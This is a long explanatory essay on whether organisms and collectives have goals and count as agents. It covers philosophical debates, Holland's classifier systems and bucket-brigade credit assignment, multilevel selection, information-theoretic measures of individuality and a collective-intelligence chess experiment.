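Organisms might have goals even if citing those goals explained nothing. The scientists and philosophers in Quanta Magazine's essay *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026) disagree more about whether organisms have goals than about how organisms behave. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that all living organisms can act for reasons of their own, and he doesn't expect a sharp line between agents and everything else. The biologist Sonia Sultan holds that agency results from ordinary physical processes, involves no conscious desire and can be tested empirically. Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a "fancy synonym" for an organism's ability to vary its behaviour. DiFrisco regards agency as a psychological concept that we can't simply apply to creatures that don't deliberate.

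Some advocates make much stronger claims than Sultan does. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue that there is no life without agency, and that agency cannot be reduced to molecules, energy or information. They count even basic metabolism as agency. In one of their examples, a cell whose membrane has become too stiff adds more unsaturated fatty acids to it, which make it more fluid. Moreno and his colleagues, by contrast, reserve the term for an organism's interactions with its surroundings.

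DiFrisco and Gawne deny that explaining such cases requires anything beyond mechanisms and natural selection. They give the example of a healing wound. If we say that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing, we learn nothing about the signals that start clotting, inflammation and cell growth. We also can't predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms. A biologist who knows the signals can better explain how wounds heal and predict when healing will go wrong, and can then use natural selection to explain why the process usually works.

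They also argue that behaviour doesn't reveal what a system's goal is. When a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, for example, its behaviour doesn't show whether death was its goal. Some theories define a goal as a state that a system reaches from many starting points and despite disturbances. By that definition, death would be a goal of all animals and staying close to the ground would be a goal of most, but nobody thinks these are their goals.

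DiFrisco and Gawne's third argument is against the idea that the organism as a whole controls its parts. To test this idea, an experimenter would have to alter the whole without altering any part, which is impossible. When biologists look for what controls a behaviour, they usually find a part. In mammals, for example, a cluster of nerve cells in the brain largely controls the body's daily rhythm. This argument does little to weaken the organisational account, in which "the whole" just means the network of parts that depend on one another. DiFrisco and Gawne call that a defensible form of holism, but they think its supporters could drop the word "agency" without losing anything.

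The science writer Philip Ball grants that some advocates have made the bold claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, but in *A response to 'Biological agency'* he accuses the pair of a category error, because they treat agency as a rival explanation when it is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Light absorption and the movement of electrons explain photosynthesis, and nobody concludes that biologists should stop talking about photosynthesis. Similarly, evolution produced organisms with goals and with eyes, and we still have to find out how each works. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular fox will give up the chase, which may depend on how hungry it is, whether it has young to look after and how dangerous the pursuit has become. Ball thinks that a theory of agency should describe how organisms combine such factors and choose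 between conflicting goals.

This is a good answer to the charge that agency competes with natural selection, but a less convincing one to the charge that the concept explains nothing. Biologists can check whether a leaf is photosynthesising by measuring the oxygen it gives off, but they have no such test for agency. One of Ball's examples shows why a test would be useful. Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its prey no less than a fox does. But phages can't propel themselves, and they reach bacteria by drifting. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would have been a better example.

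Advocates can also cite cases in which behaviour affects evolution. If some animals start to eat a new plant, Quanta Magazine notes, natural selection may begin to favour traits that help them digest it. Biologists have long studied this effect, which they call *behavioural drive*. DiFrisco replies that an animal's "decision" to try the plant is shorthand for the mechanisms that produced the behaviour. Both sides accept that what animals do can redirect their evolution, but they disagree about whether calling this behaviour agency adds anything.

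### How to test for a goal

Fulda offers a more precise account of what goals explain. Suppose a system S does φ, and we say that it does so in order to achieve ψ. This is a good explanation only if the following is also true:

If ψ had required φ* instead of φ, S would have done φ*.

A cheetah turns left when the gazelle turns left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. Its goal of catching the gazelle explains the whole pattern, including the turns it would have made but didn't, while the muscle contractions behind one turn explain only that turn. We can test whether the cheetah has this goal by changing the circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the goal requires.

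This partly answers DiFrisco and Gawne, because it gives researchers a way to reject a proposed goal. Fulda's example of a simple agent is a bacterium that swims towards glucose to get nourishment. Adler's experiments with *E. coli* count against that explanation, because the cell also swims towards chemicals that it can't metabolise, which it shouldn't do if its goal were nourishment. The goal of its swimming, if it has one, seems to be to reach certain chemicals, which are usually found where there is food. *Azospirillum brasilense* is a better candidate for seeking nourishment, because its metabolism seems to guide its swimming.

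The test can't remove all ambiguity. The goals "reach the chemical" and "keep the receptors stimulated" may predict the same movements in every experiment anyone has thought of. But scientists often have to choose between hypotheses that fit existing evidence equally well, and they respond by looking for new experiments.

Fulda thinks the organisational account misses this feature of goals. The account identifies an organism's goal with the effects that keep the organism in existence, but this doesn't settle what the organism would have done in different circumstances. The *ecological* account, due largely to the philosopher Denis Walsh, does better here. It defines an agent by its ability to select from a range of possible responses, according to what its surroundings offer and what its goals require. But it leaves open what kind of physical system can do this.

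Fulda proposes combining the ecological and organisational accounts, and compares agency to viscosity. Physicists define viscosity as a fluid's resistance to flow, without mentioning molecules, and then use molecules to explain why honey is thicker than milk. In the same way, the ecological account would define agency and the organisational account would explain how living things achieve it. Agency, however, still lacks a numerical measure like the one physicists have for viscosity. Henry Potter, who works with Mitchell on a theory of agency, told Quanta Magazine that developing measures for the different dimensions of agency is the main way to turn it into a scientific concept.

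### When goals are a useful shorthand

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether a system is the kind of thing that could have goals from whether it helps to explain the system as if it had them. Participants in this debate often confuse the two questions.

For the question about the system, they propose a thought experiment in which the thing is moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can still maintain itself for some time and, where applicable, reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only in one particular position within a larger system, any goals more plausibly belong to the larger system.

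| What we move | Where | Candidate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human gene | Within the cell nucleus | No | The cell copies it only if it sits in the right place in a longer stretch of DNA |
| A retrotransposon that codes for its own copying enzymes | Within the cell | Yes | It can insert new copies of itself elsewhere in the DNA |
| A free-living cell | Within its watery surroundings | Yes | It can feed and divide in many places |
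| An organ | Within the body | No | It dies unless a surgeon reconnects its blood supply |
| An animal or plant | Within its habitat | Usually | It needs resources but no exact position |
| A honeybee colony | Within its habitat | Yes | Beekeepers move hives routinely |

Passing the test doesn't prove that something has goals, and Bourrat and Barron hold that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a candidate does. The result also depends on our choice of environment, which they admit is partly arbitrary. They apply the test only to biological systems. A candle flame can survive a move to a new wick and can light other candles, so we can't use the test to identify what organisms have that a flame lacks.

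Although a heart fails the relocation test, "the heart is for pumping blood" is still a good explanation for many purposes. A full account of the mechanism would fill a book, covering the flow of fluids through elastic vessels, muscle contraction and nerve signals. Bourrat and Barron call the short explanation *teleonomic*, because it describes a thing as if it had a purpose. Such explanations are brief, and they also suggest hypotheses. If researchers suppose that a structure is for something, they can work out what other features it should have and look for them.

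A teleonomic explanation omits the mechanism, including the parts of it that nobody understands yet, and this can mislead researchers. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker bees, which biologists once saw as the queen's servants, there to rear her young. That description hid a more complicated relationship, in which the workers collectively control the queen. Teleonomic shorthand can also stop applying when conditions change. For example, we can't treat a heart outside a body as if it had a goal.

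## What do complex adaptive systems explain about adaptive behaviour?

By Fulda's test, a cheetah that turns whenever the gazelle turns has the goal of catching it. The test doesn't explain how the cheetah came to turn at the right moments. The American computer scientist John Holland wanted a general theory of how living and nonliving systems get better at dealing with changing surroundings, and he wanted it precise enough to run on a computer.

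Holland began with the parts of a system, which he called agents, whereas Kant, Jonas and the organisational theorists begin with a whole that keeps itself in existence. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) finds four features in all complex adaptive systems, which include markets, ecosystems, the immune system and the internet.

The agents work in *parallel*, sending and receiving many signals at once, as the proteins in a cell do. Their actions are *conditional* on which signals are present, and an action may itself be to send another signal. Their rules are *modular*, so a group of rules that works well together can serve in many situations. Holland's biological example is the Krebs cycle, a loop of eight proteins at the centre of metabolism in both bacteria and elephants. The agents also *adapt*, meaning that their rules change in ways that usually improve performance.

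Adaptation is difficult because an agent has to solve two problems. The first is working out which of its rules led to good or bad results, which Holland calls the *credit assignment* problem. A chess player, for example, learns the result only at the end of the game, and the result doesn't show which early moves mattered. The second is replacing bad rules with better ones, which is the *rule discovery* problem. Choosing new rules at random won't work, just as inserting random instructions won't improve a computer program.

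### Compressing experience

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann described much the same process in terms of information. In *Plectics* (1996), he writes that a complex adaptive system compresses the regularities it perceives in a stream of data into a *schema*, which it uses to describe or predict events, or to prescribe its own behaviour. The consequences then influence which of several competing schemata survive.

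In biological evolution the schema is the genotype, in science it is a theory, and in thinking it is an idea. Gell-Mann gave these examples in a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Competition among different schemata*, and added that Holland would call a schema an internal model. He also applied "complex adaptive system" to a single learner of this kind, which Holland would call an adaptive agent. Compression matters because a short rule that leaves out incidental details can apply to new situations, where a complete record of past ones would be little help.

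Schemata allow a system to adapt in three ways, according to Boda's notes on an article by Gell-Mann (*Murray Gell-Mann*, 2020). The system can respond to a change by using a schema it already has, or it can revise the schema. If neither works well enough, the system may die out and be replaced by systems with better schemata. When *E. coli* tumbles less often in rising sugar, it is using a schema. According to Forrest and Mitchell (2016), Holland thought that swimming bacteria rely on a tacit model of this sort, which they acquired over evolutionary time. A thermostat also responds to changes, but it does not revise its rule.

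Gell-Mann counted neural networks on computers as complex adaptive systems. Training a language model fits his description well, since it compresses regularities in a vast amount of text into a set of numbers. When the model runs inside a software agent, those numbers usually stay fixed, and anything the agent learns goes into its record of events.

### Signals, rules and reservoirs

Holland's *classifier system* turns these ideas into an algorithm that specifies a single agent completely. The agent has five parts:

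- *Detectors* turn facts about the surroundings into signals.
- A *signal list* holds the signals present at the moment, and is the agent's internal state. A signal lasts for one step, so a rule has to keep sending it if it is to stay on the list.
- *Classifiers* are if–then rules that look for certain signals and send others.
- *Effectors* act on the surroundings when certain signals are on the list.
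- *Reservoirs* hold quantities, such as food, that typically run down at a constant rate. While a reservoir is close to empty, a signal to that effect keeps appearing on the list.

The reservoirs define what the agent needs. Its performance depends on how efficiently it keeps them filled.

Every signal is a string of 1s and 0s of a fixed length. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain the symbol #, which matches either digit. This lets a rule ignore details that don't matter. For example, the signal 10011 satisfies the conditions 1#### and 10#11, but not 0#### or 10111. A condition with *m* of these symbols covers 2ᵐ signals, so 1#### covers sixteen and 10#11 covers two.

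The program then repeats the following cycle:

1. The detectors add their signals to the list.
2. Every rule checks its conditions against every signal.
3. The program clears the list.
4. The rules whose conditions matched compete, and the winners put their signals on the list.
5. Winning rules make and receive payments that change their strengths, under a procedure called the *bucket brigade*.
6. New rules, bred by a *genetic algorithm*, take the place of weak ones.
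7. The effectors act, and the surroundings change.

Several rules can win at once, because each winner only adds a signal. An agent can therefore respond to a new situation with a new combination of rules, without a special rule for it.

Holland and Burks's 1987 patent, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, describes a simulated robot that uses such rules to find objects of a particular kind. The robot turns until the object is in the centre of its view, lines up its direction of travel, moves forward and stops beside the object. Holland and Burks supplied these rules themselves, so the example shows how rules can coordinate a robot's behaviour but not how they can improve it.

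### How an early step gets credit

The bucket brigade addresses the credit assignment problem. It takes its name from a line of people who pass buckets of water from hand to hand to put out a fire. Each rule has a *strength*, a number that estimates how useful it has been. When its conditions match, it makes a bid:

b = c × r × s

Here s is the rule's strength and r is its specificity, the number of positions in its condition that are not #. The constant c is well below 1. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) suggests values such as 1/4 or 1/8. A winning rule loses the amount of its bid, which the program divides equally among the rules whose signals triggered it. Holland compares the rules to middlemen in an economy. If a reward arrives from the surroundings, the rules active at that moment share it.

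Suppose a robot's charger is behind a door, and the robot has three rules for reaching it:

- OPEN: if the battery is low and the door is shut, open the door.
- ENTER: if the door is open and OPEN has just sent its signal, go through.
- PLUG: if the charger is within reach and ENTER has just sent its signal, plug in.

The battery is the reservoir, and only PLUG refills it. Suppose each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, and a refill adds 50. OPEN responds only to signals from outside the set of rules, so no other rule receives its payment.

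In round 1, OPEN pays 10 and gets 10 back from ENTER, which in turn gets 10 from PLUG. PLUG pays 10 and receives the reward of 50, so it finishes at 140. In round 2, PLUG therefore bids 14, so ENTER finishes 4 ahead. In round 3, ENTER bids 10.4, which gives OPEN its first gain.

| After round | OPEN | ENTER | PLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 140.0 |
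| 2 | 100.0 | 104.0 | 176.0 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 4 | 101.5 | 120.9 | 237.6 |
| 5 | 103.4 | 132.6 | 263.8 |

If this continues, all three rules approach a strength of 500, a tenth of which equals the reward of 50. OPEN passes 300 in the 27th round. It never receives the reward directly, and the program keeps no record of the order in which the rules acted. OPEN gains credit only because it regularly creates situations in which a profitable rule can act.

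A rule can't gain credit just by sending the right signal. A fourth rule, KNOCK, might respond to the shut door by sending the same signal as OPEN but leave the door shut. ENTER then wouldn't act, so KNOCK would lose the strength it bid and receive nothing. If KNOCK won five times, its strength would fall from 100 to 59, and it would become less and less likely to win again.

The method is slow when the early steps come long before the reward, because credit takes about n repetitions to travel back n steps. Holland's solution is a general rule that stays active throughout a plan. In his example, a "going home" rule stays active whatever the day's errands and wherever the car is parked. Because the rule is still active on arrival, it shares in the reward, and the next time it passes some of this gain directly to the rule that started the plan.

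### Crossing two strong rules

The bucket brigade can only rank the rules an agent already has. The genetic algorithm makes new ones from the strong rules, on the assumption that they contain parts worth reusing. Its main operation is *crossover*. *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a later patent by Holland and Burks, describes it step by step. The program chooses two strong rules and a random place to cut them. It joins the start of each to the end of the other, and the two new rules replace two weak ones. Occasionally the program also changes a single symbol at random, which is called mutation.

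Suppose the robot's detectors report whether the object ahead is warm, humming, tall, near and lit, in that order, and the signal 00001 makes the robot approach it. Here the cut falls after the third position:

```
Parent 1   11#|##/00001   if warm and humming, approach
Parent 2   ###|11/00001   if near and lit, approach

Child 1    11#|11/00001   if warm, humming, near and lit, approach
Child 2    ###|##/00001   whatever it is, approach
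```

Suppose a nearby charger is warm, humming, near and lit, while a heater is only warm and humming and a lamp is only near and lit. The first child then picks out chargers better than either parent. Its specificity is 4, so at equal strength it bids twice as much as either parent. The second child is useless because its specificity is 0, so it always bids 0 and will hardly ever win. Crossover produces many failures like this, but it searches more efficiently than random guessing because it combines conditions that have already worked.

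### Adaptation without a controller

In the charger example, the robot learns to carry out three actions in the right order, though no rule describes the whole sequence. Each rule needs only to respond to the signals present and exchange credit with its neighbours. Holland's theory mainly explains how adaptive behaviour that looks planned can result from many simple rules, provided that credit reaches the useful rules and new rules reuse parts of old ones.

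There is good evidence that such mechanisms can work. Forrest and Mitchell report that researchers used classifier systems to play poker and control gas pipelines, and that the bucket brigade anticipated methods now standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Holland and his colleagues also built an artificial stock market in which traders learned to forecast prices. It reproduced several features of real markets that had been hard to explain. Economic theory at the time had trouble explaining bubbles and crashes because it mostly assumed fully rational traders.

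It is harder to show that natural systems adapt in this way. Holland regarded his programs as extended thought experiments, which show what could happen rather than what does. Forrest and Mitchell say the most controversial part of his work is the extent to which his principles govern real adaptive systems.

Experiments have also challenged some of the details. Holland expected bidding to produce *default hierarchies*, in which a general rule covers most cases and more specific rules outbid it in the exceptions. The specific rules would also help the general rule survive, by outbidding it where it would otherwise lose the amount it bid. Wilson, in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, found that competitive bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged such hierarchies, though they could form under a somewhat different algorithm. Wilson used a simplified system, which may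 not behave as the standard one does. The results cast doubt on the auction, but not on the idea that credit can travel backwards through local payments.

"Without a controller" also needs some qualification, because the robot's learning is centrally managed even though its behaviour is not. No part of the program decides where the robot should go, but the program compares all the bids, chooses the parents and deletes the weak rules. The later patent adds a "monitor-accountant" that collects statistics on the whole system and triggers the creation of new rules when performance drops. A bacterium has no obvious counterpart to this central management. Natural selection has a similar effect on a population of bacteria, but it acts through births and deaths, without anything comparing the candidates.

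### Whose standard of success?

Holland treats a rule as a hypothesis about the surroundings. Events can confirm or disconfirm it, so it can be wrong. Gell-Mann, whom Boda quotes, describes some common ways this happens. A system that looks for regularities often finds false ones in random data, which he thought might account for much superstition. A schema can also outlast the conditions that made it useful, if they change faster than the system can.

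This looks like the normativity that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, but a rule in a classifier system succeeds only if it leads to reward, so we have to ask where the reward comes from. A chess-playing machine has a well-defined measure of fitness because its designers supply one. When fitness arises within the system, Gell-Mann found it hard to define without the circular claim that "whatever wins is fit by definition".

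The later patent is on the designer's side of this divide. Its "payoff monitor" contains a formulation of the goal and triggers a reward when the system achieves it. The reservoirs that Holland describes in 2006 are subtler. The modeller specifies only that the robot's battery runs down and that certain acts refill it, and the search for the charger develops without anyone writing "find the charger" into the robot. But the modeller still chooses the reservoirs and decides that filling them strengthens rules. If the modeller rewarded draining the battery instead, the same algorithm would produce a robot that kept away from chargers. In this report's terms, finding the charger is still a derived goal, even though it emerges during learning.

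### Agents at the outset

A classifier system is one agent because the modeller has put its rules in one list and given them one set of detectors. The theory doesn't explain what makes the rules belong together. Holland's more ambitious Echo model also leaves an agent's unity unexplained. Its agents competed for resources, formed trading relationships and symbiotic groups, and sometimes deceived their competitors by mimicry, but everything in a run developed from a single minimal agent that was present from the start.

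Gell-Mann enjoyed models in which a society emerges from simplified individuals, but he thought that anyone modelling actual human societies would also have to put in higher levels of organisation, such as cities, firms and nations, by hand.

Holland acknowledged this gap. He wrote in 2006 that all complex adaptive systems have boundaries within boundaries, as a body contains organs and organs contain cells. Without boundaries there are no individuals with their own histories, and without those histories selection has nothing to act on. But he knew of no theory or general model that identified mechanisms sufficient to form boundaries in an initially uniform system. He suggested that new agents might form where resources become concentrated, but he listed boundaries among the causes of that concentration. He also proposed building artificial chemistries in which boundaries could form.

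Varela, Maturana and Uribe had built something of the kind in 1974, when they simulated a membrane forming around a catalyst. A single model that relied on an unreported rule is far from the general theory Holland wanted, but it addresses the question his classifier systems leave out. Unlike those systems, the membrane repairs itself, but it can't learn as they do.

Holland does therefore presuppose agents, but this is a serious criticism only of someone who uses his theory to say what an agent is. Holland wanted to explain adaptation. He pointed out that biology has advanced rapidly without a sharp definition of life, and the study of adaptation can likewise advance without a definition of agency.

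### A battery and a metabolism

The reservoirs are the part of Holland's theory that most resembles the biological account. Like a cell's supply of food, a reservoir runs down, and the agent has to act to refill it. In his primer *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland wrote that such systems can function, or continue to exist, only if they keep adapting.

However, nothing in the classifier system's cycle makes this true of the agent. If the reservoir reaches zero, no step of the cycle responds, and the rules go on matching signals and making bids as before. In Egbert's model of a cell, by contrast, the molecules that must not run out also make more of themselves, so a shortage of them directly weakens the process that could end it.

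A modeller can add an instruction to delete any agent whose reservoir is empty. The agent then has to refill its reservoir to survive, but only because of that instruction. The modeller could just as easily delete agents with full reservoirs, whereas no one could make a bacterium survive without food by changing a line of instructions.

Holland and Burks also propose a "head tax" that regularly takes a little strength from every rule, in order to remove rules that never bid. The tax would also make the three charger rules depend on one another in a way that resembles precariousness. OPEN would lose its strength if it received none from ENTER, ENTER would lose its strength if it received none from PLUG, and PLUG would gain none if OPEN left the door shut.

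The rules sustain only their strengths in this way. A computer stores a rule with a strength of 0.01 as reliably as one with a strength of 500, and a rule disappears only when the program overwrites it. The rules also don't make one another, because the genetic algorithm makes them, and no rule produces the genetic algorithm.

The case changes somewhat if a real robot runs the program on its own battery. An empty battery then stops every rule, whatever the modeller has written. But the rules remain stored, just as the wires remain in place in Nave's electricity control centre. They work as before once somebody recharges the robot.

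## When is a system of many agents itself an agent?

An ant colony behaves much like a single animal, though nobody assembles it the way a programmer assembles Holland's classifier rules. A forest also consists of many organisms that respond to one another, but few people would call it an agent. The difference should come from how the members are related.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In *Two meanings of complex adaptive systems*, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson (2016) distinguishes two senses of the term. He uses CAS1 for systems that are adaptive as a whole, such as brains, immune systems and colonies of social insects. He uses CAS2 for systems whose members each follow adaptive strategies, whether or not the system as a whole is adaptive. His examples of CAS2 are the biosphere and ecosystems with many species.

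Under Wilson's rule, a system is adaptive as a whole only if natural selection acts at the level of the whole. Ant colonies meet this condition because colonies that forage and defend themselves well leave more new colonies. Selection among the members of a system, however, tends to undermine its organisation. The study of selection at several levels at once is called *multilevel selection theory*.

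An invented example shows how the levels can conflict. Two groups of 100 animals contain helpers and free-riders, and *p* is the share of helpers in a group. Each free-rider has 2 + 5*p* offspring and each helper has 1 + 5*p*, and offspring are the same type as their parent. Animals of both types have more offspring in a group with more helpers, but a helper has one fewer than a free-rider in the same group.

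| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers among the parents | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per helper | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring per free-rider | 6 | 3 | |
| Helpers among the offspring | 400 of 520 (77%) | 40 of 280 (14%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

The share of helpers falls in each group but rises overall, because the group with more helpers grows faster.

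If the offspring then mix and form new groups at random, every group has about 55% helpers. No group outgrows another, and within each one a helper has 3.75 offspring and a free-rider has 4.75. The share of helpers falls to 49%, so one generation of selection within groups cancels the gain from selection between groups. If groups A and B stay separate instead, helpers reach 62% of the total after three generations, but free-riders keep spreading inside group A. Helpers fall below half of the total in the seventh generation and eventually almost disappear.

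Helpers can persist in a group if something limits competition within it. In many ant species most workers don't reproduce, so a worker that shirks usually has no offspring to inherit the tendency. Competition among an animal's cells is limited in a similar way, because the cells descend from one fertilised egg and most leave no descendants after the body dies.

Wilson says only that lower-level selection *tends* to undermine the whole, and the immune system is an exception. When an infection begins, the immune cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply fastest. This selection among cells helps the animal because selection among animals has shaped what the cells compete for.

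We can use the rule to predict which systems will be well organised, but not which of them are agents. A brain is adaptive because selection acted on the animals that had brains, even though a brain doesn't reproduce by itself. The same is true of a heart, which hardly anyone considers an agent. Wilson also applies the rule to human societies. If it holds there, we can't assume that an economy works well as a whole just because its members pursue their own interests. However, people can adopt a law because they foresee its effect on everyone, without any selection between societies.

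### Unity of purpose

Okasha proposes a related condition for treating something as an agent, which he calls *unity of purpose*. According to the philosopher Robert A. Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, an organism has unity of purpose when its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness. For example, the roots and spines of a cactus both help it survive and reproduce. Okasha thinks that treating something as an agent will hinder our understanding of it if its traits evolved for conflicting goals.

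Genes within one organism can have conflicting interests. Many plants make both pollen and seeds, but their mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through the seeds. A mitochondrial gene that makes the plant male-sterile, or unable to make pollen, therefore loses nothing, and it benefits if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Most of the plant's other genes lose one of their two routes into the next generation. Okasha concludes that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, although we can think of it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

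Cancer is a conflict between cells. Cells that divide faster than their neighbours become more common within the body, like the free-riders in group A, even though the tumour may kill the animal and die with it. Selection among animals has produced defences against this, such as damaged cells destroying themselves.

Ant colonies have conflicts too. In the red fire ant, workers that carry one version of a particular gene behead queens that carry only the other version, which they probably recognise by smell. This behaviour helps the workers' version of the gene spread, whether or not it helps the colony. Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they closely resemble organisms, because members' selfish interests can destroy a group's unity of purpose.

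Robert Wilson objects that if unity of purpose had to be complete, probably no organism would have it, because conflicts between genes are so widespread. Okasha allows some disunity, but this makes it less clear when we should treat the plant's genes, rather than the plant, as agents. We could equally say that the plant tolerates its sterility. This seems a good objection to using the condition as a strict test, but the condition is still useful if we treat it as a matter of degree. A person with a small tumour can still walk to a doctor, while a colony whose workers all laid their own eggs and neglected the brood would soon stop functioning.

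### Measuring individuality

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose a way to measure how far something is an individual. Ideally, visitors to another planet could use such a method without knowing what its living things looked like. The basic idea is that an individual carries information from its past into its future. We divide whatever we are observing into a system S and an environment E, and calculate

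A* = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub>) = H(S<sub>n+1</sub>) − H(S<sub>n+1</sub> | S<sub>n</sub>)

Here S<sub>n</sub> is the system's state at time *n*. The first H is our uncertainty about the next state, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The second H is the uncertainty that remains once we know the present state. A* is therefore the amount that the present state tells us about the next one. Krakauer and colleagues call it *organismal individuality*, and they define two further quantities:

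- *Colonial individuality*, A = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub> | E<sub>n</sub>), is what the system's present state tells us about its next state if we already know the state of the environment.
- *Environmental determination*, nC = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; E<sub>n</sub> | S<sub>n</sub>), is what the environment tells us if we already know the state of the system.

Three invented systems, each with two equally common states, show how these measures differ.

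| How the system behaves | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its state nine times in ten, whatever the environment does | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| It copies the environment, which keeps its own state nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| It stays the same or switches, depending on an environment that changes at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The system in the second row is like a weathercock whose current position predicts its next one well, but only because the wind shifts slowly. This system has the same organismal individuality as the first, so a high A* doesn't show that a system maintains itself. A pendulum would also have a high A*. Krakauer and colleagues recognise that more is needed, and suggest that mechanisms for monitoring internal states and correcting deviations help to distinguish living things from other physical systems. This is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

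The measures also can't determine where an individual ends. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into system and environment, which is more than a million for 20 variables. We can't just choose the division with the highest score, because A* and A never fall when we add more of the environment to the system. Krakauer and colleagues say that finding precise boundaries would require some penalty for size, but they don't specify one. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) tries to separate individuals by intervening on them, since two exact copies can't be told apart by the information they contain.

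In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores for group size and applied them to a simulated ecosystem. Organisms in the simulation reproduced more or less often depending on which other species were present, and their offspring sometimes mutated into new species. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher organismal individuality than single species. Above a rate of about 0.04, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations remained.

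The result may seem to count against David Sloan Wilson's rule, because no group in this simulation reproduces as a unit. Rajpal and colleagues argue that it indicates a different kind of selection, which favours groups that persist. But a high score shows only that a group's past predicts its future, not that its members work for its benefit. The high-scoring groups of six species had markedly one-sided relationships, including those between predators and prey, whose numbers may predict each other well because one eats the other.

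### Chess without a player

In ordinary chess, one player moves all the pieces on a side. In *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kofman, Campitelli and Levin (2025) replaced the black player with a separate simple program for each piece. A piece could detect other pieces only within a certain distance, and it could not remember earlier moves or plan ahead. It kept count of how long it had gone without capturing anything, which they called its hunger, and how long it had gone without moving. The pieces also shared some information, such as the position of the enemy king.

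In the first version of the experiment, Kofman and colleagues wrote the rules by hand. If any pieces could capture, the one that had waited longest, counting both hunger and time since its last move, did so. Otherwise, undefended pieces in danger had priority. In the second version, 13 numbers, or "genes", determined how much weight each piece gave to factors such as danger, hunger and closeness to the enemy king. Each piece scored its possible moves, and the program played the move with the highest score. A genetic algorithm improved the genes over 500 generations. All the pieces on a side had the same genes, whose fitness was the proportion of games that side won.

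The opponent was Stockfish, a very strong chess program that Kofman and colleagues weakened by making it play its second- or third-best move. Black won none of 50 games when its pieces moved at random, about 20% with the handwritten rules and up to 44% after evolution. Kofman and colleagues estimate black's Elo rating at 750 on average and 1,050 at best; a novice might be rated about 1,000. These estimates seem too high. They rate the weakened Stockfish at about 500, and a player that won 44% of its games against such an opponent and drew the rest would have a rating below 700.

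The evolved genes fit David Sloan Wilson's rule well. Selection acted on whole sides, and the pieces on a side couldn't compete genetically because their genes were identical. Hunger mainly served the individual piece, and its weight, which could range from 0 to 5, was between 0.05 and 0.2 in the best sets of genes. Selecting pieces for their own captures instead would show whether hunger returns and the side wins less often.

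Kofman and colleagues describe checkmate as a purpose of the collective that emerges without being specifically encoded in the algorithm. No piece has a rule for giving checkmate, but the experimenters supplied the goal indirectly, through a genetic algorithm that rewarded winning and a gene that controlled how strongly pieces approached the enemy king.

It is also doubtful that the side pursues checkmate. Campitelli, a chess coach for 15 years, played several games against it and compared it to a clever six-year-old who has just learned the rules. It noticed captures well but seemed to have no concept of check, and gave checkmate only by chance. Its pieces often crowded round the enemy king until the king had no legal move, ending the game in stalemate. By Fulda's test, a side pursuing checkmate would have moved differently in those positions. Adding a drive to threaten enemy pieces made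 checkmate more likely, but it also led the queen to capture pawns and be captured in return.

The evolved side is adaptive as a whole, and it senses and responds flexibly enough to be an agent in Okasha's "intelligent" sense. It is not an agent on the biological account, because its existence doesn't depend on how it plays. Even if a side loses every piece but its king, the program restores all its pieces for the next game.

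### People, laptops and companies

Tomczyk argues that a system can be an autonomous agent without being alive as a whole, if it meets the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. For example, when a person solves a problem with a computer, each continually affects what the other does next. Tomczyk holds that together they form a system that sets its own boundaries, acts on its surroundings and pursues something it values. The person is responsible for all of this, but Tomczyk thinks it doesn't matter which part of a system meets the conditions.

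In support, Tomczyk cites Fred Cummins's discussion of a kitten warmed by its mother. The kitten is not an agent by itself, but if we treat the whole cat family as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from within that system, which then seems to meet the conditions.

This argument is too permissive about norms. A broken laptop is bad for the person who needs it, but nothing seems to be good or bad for the person-plus-laptop apart from what is good or bad for the person, so the larger system's norm comes from one of its parts.

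Groups are a stronger case. A company can go bankrupt even if all its employees immediately find better jobs, so its success is not the same as theirs. *Hierarchical Agency* suggests that describing a corporation as having goals and beliefs is often useful, whereas looking at individuals is probably a better way to predict what a random crowd will do. But the usefulness of describing a company this way doesn't show that it produces and maintains itself.

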